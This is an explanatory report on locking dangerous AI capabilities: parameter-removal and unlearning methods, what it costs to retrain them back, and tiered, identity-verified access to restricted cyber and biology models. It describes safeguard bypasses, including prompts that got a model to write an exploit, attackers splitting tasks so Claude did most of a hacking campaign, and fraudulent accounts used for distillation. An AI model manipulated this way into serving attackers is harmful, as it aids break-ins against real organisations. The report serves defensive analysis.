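Filters miss some dangerous documents and flag harmless ones. One biology classifier caught 98% of dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Developers can instead train a model on everything but confine the dangerous knowledge to a few parameters, which they can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea and used it to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after retraining on virology, that model did noticeably worse on the subject than an ordinary one.

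*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and tested it by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off for articles labelled as other subjects, so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

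The method handled unlabelled articles well. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in biology, training on unlabelled biology articles also changed mostly those parameters. With a filter, the whole model would have learned from those articles. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to restore each version of the model to normal:

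| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million |

Deleting parameters isn't a capability lock on its own, because it provides no way to restore the ability. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) created a lock by keeping the parameters in separate modules that a provider can switch on for approved users. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each combination. Switching on several modules at once didn't make any of them less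 effective.

The modules resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in O'Brien and colleagues' test. Roland and colleagues say a larger attack should recover some of the ability even from filtered models. They found the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading models. They don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

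Each module has 49.2 million parameters, or about 98 MB at 16 bits. A provider could release the main model publicly and keep the modules on its own servers, or encrypt them so that only approved hardware can run them. But a leaked module would restore its ability for everyone who had downloaded the main model. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate, such as finding security flaws to repair and finding security flaws to exploit.

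### The cost of teaching it again

| Method | Cost to ordinary use | Retraining tested | What else defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or key in the prompt | About one point on MMLU for SudoLM on Llama 3 | One example to a few hundred restored most of the ability | A leaked key, or sometimes a synonym |
| Unlearning | Small in the best recent methods | 13 million tokens fully restored a small model | Retraining on harmless text |
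| Tamper-resistant training | Worse at following instructions | Several hundred steps or fewer broke earlier defences | Attacks that need no retraining |
| Filtering the training data | Little outside the removed subject | Withstood about 300 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Documents in the prompt |
| Removable parameters | About 6% more training computing | 92 million tokens fully restored a small model | A leaked module, if the developer kept one |

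The evidence mostly suggests that restoring an ability a model has learned and then hidden takes less training than teaching it a new one. Within a single experiment, the difference was usually a factor of seven to 13, although document filtering in Rathi and Radford's study is an exception. The password experiments fit this pattern best, since one example of good code can't teach a model to program.

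Retraining a model to restore an ability can still take little computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, retraining Shilov and colleagues' small model on 92 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, or six minutes on one H100 working at 40% of its peak speed. A model with 70 billion parameters would take about 27 chip-hours if it needed the same amount of text, though large models may need more or less. For an attacker with any real budget, finding the right text is likely to be harder than paying for the computing. Medical papers are easy to download, but reliable instructions for building a weapon are much scarcer, and an attacker who isn't an expert may not be able to tell good ones from bad.

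An attacker who has the text may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with a particular scientific abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering helped against an attack that filtering alone did not stop. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

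It's unclear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents could also read them. A capable model could still help by explaining the documents, connecting them and correcting the reader's mistakes. A test where a single abstract contains the answer doesn't measure that help.

A provider that keeps its weights private could use this weakness as a lock. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous knowledge and letting only trusted users connect it to a library that contains that knowledge. The provider could then change the library or withdraw a user's access without retraining the model.

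## Access tied to authorised users

A provider can control access to a whole model in the same way as it can control access to a library of dangerous knowledge. Users send requests over the internet and never receive the weights, and software on the provider's servers controls what the model will do for each account. Most capability locks in everyday use work this way. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used such locks to give approved users hacking and biology abilities that they withheld from the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's policy as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

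### From identity check to ban

The lock is a chain of six steps:

1. The provider checks who the applicant is. For some features, Anthropic asks for a passport or similar document and a live selfie, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.
2. The approved user gets a credential, such as a login or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request).
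3. The provider puts the account in a tier, which determines the models it can use and the kinds of work they will do.
4. Filters check requests and answers against the rules for that tier.
5. The provider logs the traffic and looks for misuse that no single request would reveal.
6. If it finds misuse, it suspends the account.

Anyone who steals an approved user's credential gets that user's access, however carefully the provider checked the user's identity. Providers have therefore begun to require logins that a fake website can't capture. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that individual accounts in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme have needed a physical security key since September 2026. Anthropic gave users in its lowest cybersecurity tier until 15 December to adopt similar logins and stop using API keys, according to *Anthropic,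 Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). These measures make theft harder, but an approved user can still log in and pass the model's answers to somebody else.

### What the filters change

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write code to exploit a security flaw that was already public. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the code but wouldn't run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepared the attack on the live server and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

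Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, and a small approved group got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. On Fable, AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told why. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Unlike a password trained into the weights, the classifiers are separate from the model, so Anthropic can replace them without retraining it.

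The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a trick that gets slightly past them is likely to reach only routine work. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. About a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

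The filters also make the public model less useful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, in the next version, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a coding benchmark and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic had already relaxed the safeguards. Public users could look for security flaws but not develop exploits, and the cybersecurity filters interrupted coding sessions about 60% less often than before. The biology filters were also 85% less likely to react to harmless basic questions. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

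### Who qualifies

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained about AI models refusing legitimate security work. In August OpenAI divided its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Both companies also have programmes for biology.

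| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models with filters adjusted for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers and testers | Models trained for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos and other models for work such as malware analysis |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same models for authorised test attacks |
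| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only | The same models with the fewest blocks |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos for professional biology research |
| OpenAI Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted service for biology |

Higher tiers require stricter identity and security checks. Anthropic lets independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software apply for Defense Access. Some uses, including writing ransomware, stay blocked for everyone, according to Cycode, a security company in the programme. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Anthropic runs its biology programme in partnership with the US government.

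### What approved users have found

Anthropic's first restricted release, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time the project added about 150 more organisations in June. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the total at more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, which may include less serious ones.

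OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November only to a few approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's hacking ability from High to Critical.

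Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, a common first step in developing drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, whereas 10% to 15% is typical. Fable sends this kind of research question to a weaker model.

These results show how useful the restricted models are to approved users and how much an attacker could gain from a stolen account, but not how well the locks keep attackers out. Finding flaws is also only the first step in making software safer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the many flaws its partners had found.

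### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreign national used either model. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. An account lock can distinguish between users only by facts that the provider has checked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

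The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive abilities. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it says government testers also considered its safeguards extremely strong.

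Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

The law firm Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests it didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed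 the order and weren't legally required to. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The government stopped people around the world from using two models by sending one company a letter. If it had relied on expiring chip licences, it would have had to wait for the current ones to run out.

### False and stolen identities

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes the largest documented abuse of this kind. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

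The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million ÷ 24,000), which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Banning one account removed only about 0.005% of a 20,000-account network, and the reseller opened another.

These were ordinary accounts, and getting into a restricted tier is harder. But Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes that people most often abused to set up fraudulent accounts, along with discounts for education and start-ups. Even a good identity check can fail against someone who keeps applying. Suppose a check catches 99% of false applications and an attacker submits 100 of them under different names. If the results are independent, then:

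chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Limiting the higher tiers to organisations helps, because inventing 100 convincing companies takes much more work than inventing 100 people.

Attackers can also take over genuine accounts. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using API keys stolen from its customers to access AI models, and of selling that access to others. The identity check had worked in those cases, but the provider had wrongly assumed that whoever held the key was the approved customer.

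### Approved users and divided tasks

A dishonest employee of an approved company has already passed the check. The provider can confirm that a tester works for a real security firm, but has more difficulty confirming that the firm has permission to attack a particular server. In OpenAI's demonstration, the request named a live server and included no proof of permission. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will depend on knowing which systems users are targeting and whether their work is authorised. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within limits set by the researcher using it. This training should prevent accidents, but it doesn't help if the researcher lies about those limits.

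Attackers can also divide a job into parts that look harmless. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it blamed on a group working for the Chinese state. The hackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks and told it that it was working for a security firm. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Tiered access makes such a cover story less useful, because permission depends on the account and not on what the user claims in a prompt. It does less to stop attackers from splitting a job into small tasks.

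When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping records of their use for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It has since exempted some customers. The records are most useful when an attacker sends every part of the attack through accounts that Anthropic can link to each other. But an attacker could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a restricted model and the openly harmful ones to an open-weight model, so that neither provider's logs would contain the whole plan.

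### Copying a model through its answers

The developers behind the 24,000 accounts wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a typical prompt, they asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a request is unremarkable on its own, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

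It is unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic argues that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it competes with them and hasn't published a measurement of the improvement. The amount of text copied is a poor guide, because a few good examples of reasoning can improve a model more than a large amount of ordinary text. DeepSeek's share was small. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, it would have totalled 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can guide training directly.

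Filters limit what others can copy from Claude, since nobody can train a model on exploits that Claude refused to write. The three campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and software tool use, which are available to the public and also useful for hacking. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one known method of extracting the model's private reasoning, at first only for new API accounts. But Anthropic can't withdraw anything that a rival has already copied.

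### Quick repairs, but only on the provider's servers

Anthropic built its new classifier in about two weeks, and it then protected every copy of Fable 5 on Anthropic's service. Users couldn't refuse the update, whereas owners of unlocked mining cards can refuse Nvidia's. A jailbreak can still be a class break, because a prompt that works for one user may work for everyone, but a fix reaches every user too. The provider can also suspend a user immediately.

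These controls don't help once the weights leave the provider's servers. A thief could run them without an account, filters or logs, and anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. Even a perfect lock on Fable 5 wouldn't have stopped someone from using Kimi K2.7 to get the exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get similar models. How much time they have depends on other developers as well as on the lock.

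### Privacy

Approved users have to accept closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as one in which users accept more surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. The monitoring logs may contain details of flaws that a company hasn't fixed yet, which would be valuable to a thief. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring now comes close to "potential government visibility".

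Anthropic replies that it doesn't train models on this data, records every time an employee looks at it and almost always deletes it after 30 days. It has also developed a system that keeps the logs on the customer's own cloud storage and checks them automatically. By default, the customer does any human review, which could work well for a bank with one dishonest employee but less well if the customer is the attacker. Until the system is ready, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows some security customers to keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores no data, which will make it harder for Anthropic to detect divided tasks in those accounts.

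### Unequal access

*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that large companies can afford the required contracts, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't. Those volunteers still have to deal with the flaws that other people's AI systems find in their software, which the large companies also depend on.

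Anthropic has responded by accepting individual applicants, offering free security scans to open-source projects and setting up a $35 million fund to help secure them. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, so it doesn't directly pay anyone for the time it takes to review and install fixes.

Another response is to share the model's results without giving people direct access to it. Anthropic's scanning product uses Mythos to examine a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. OpenAI also lets approved security companies build its restricted models into their products. More defenders can benefit this way, but they can't use the model for work the product's designers didn't anticipate.

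Defenders outside the United States have had to wait longer for some models. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at first, while Anthropic and the US government worked out how to extend access to other countries.
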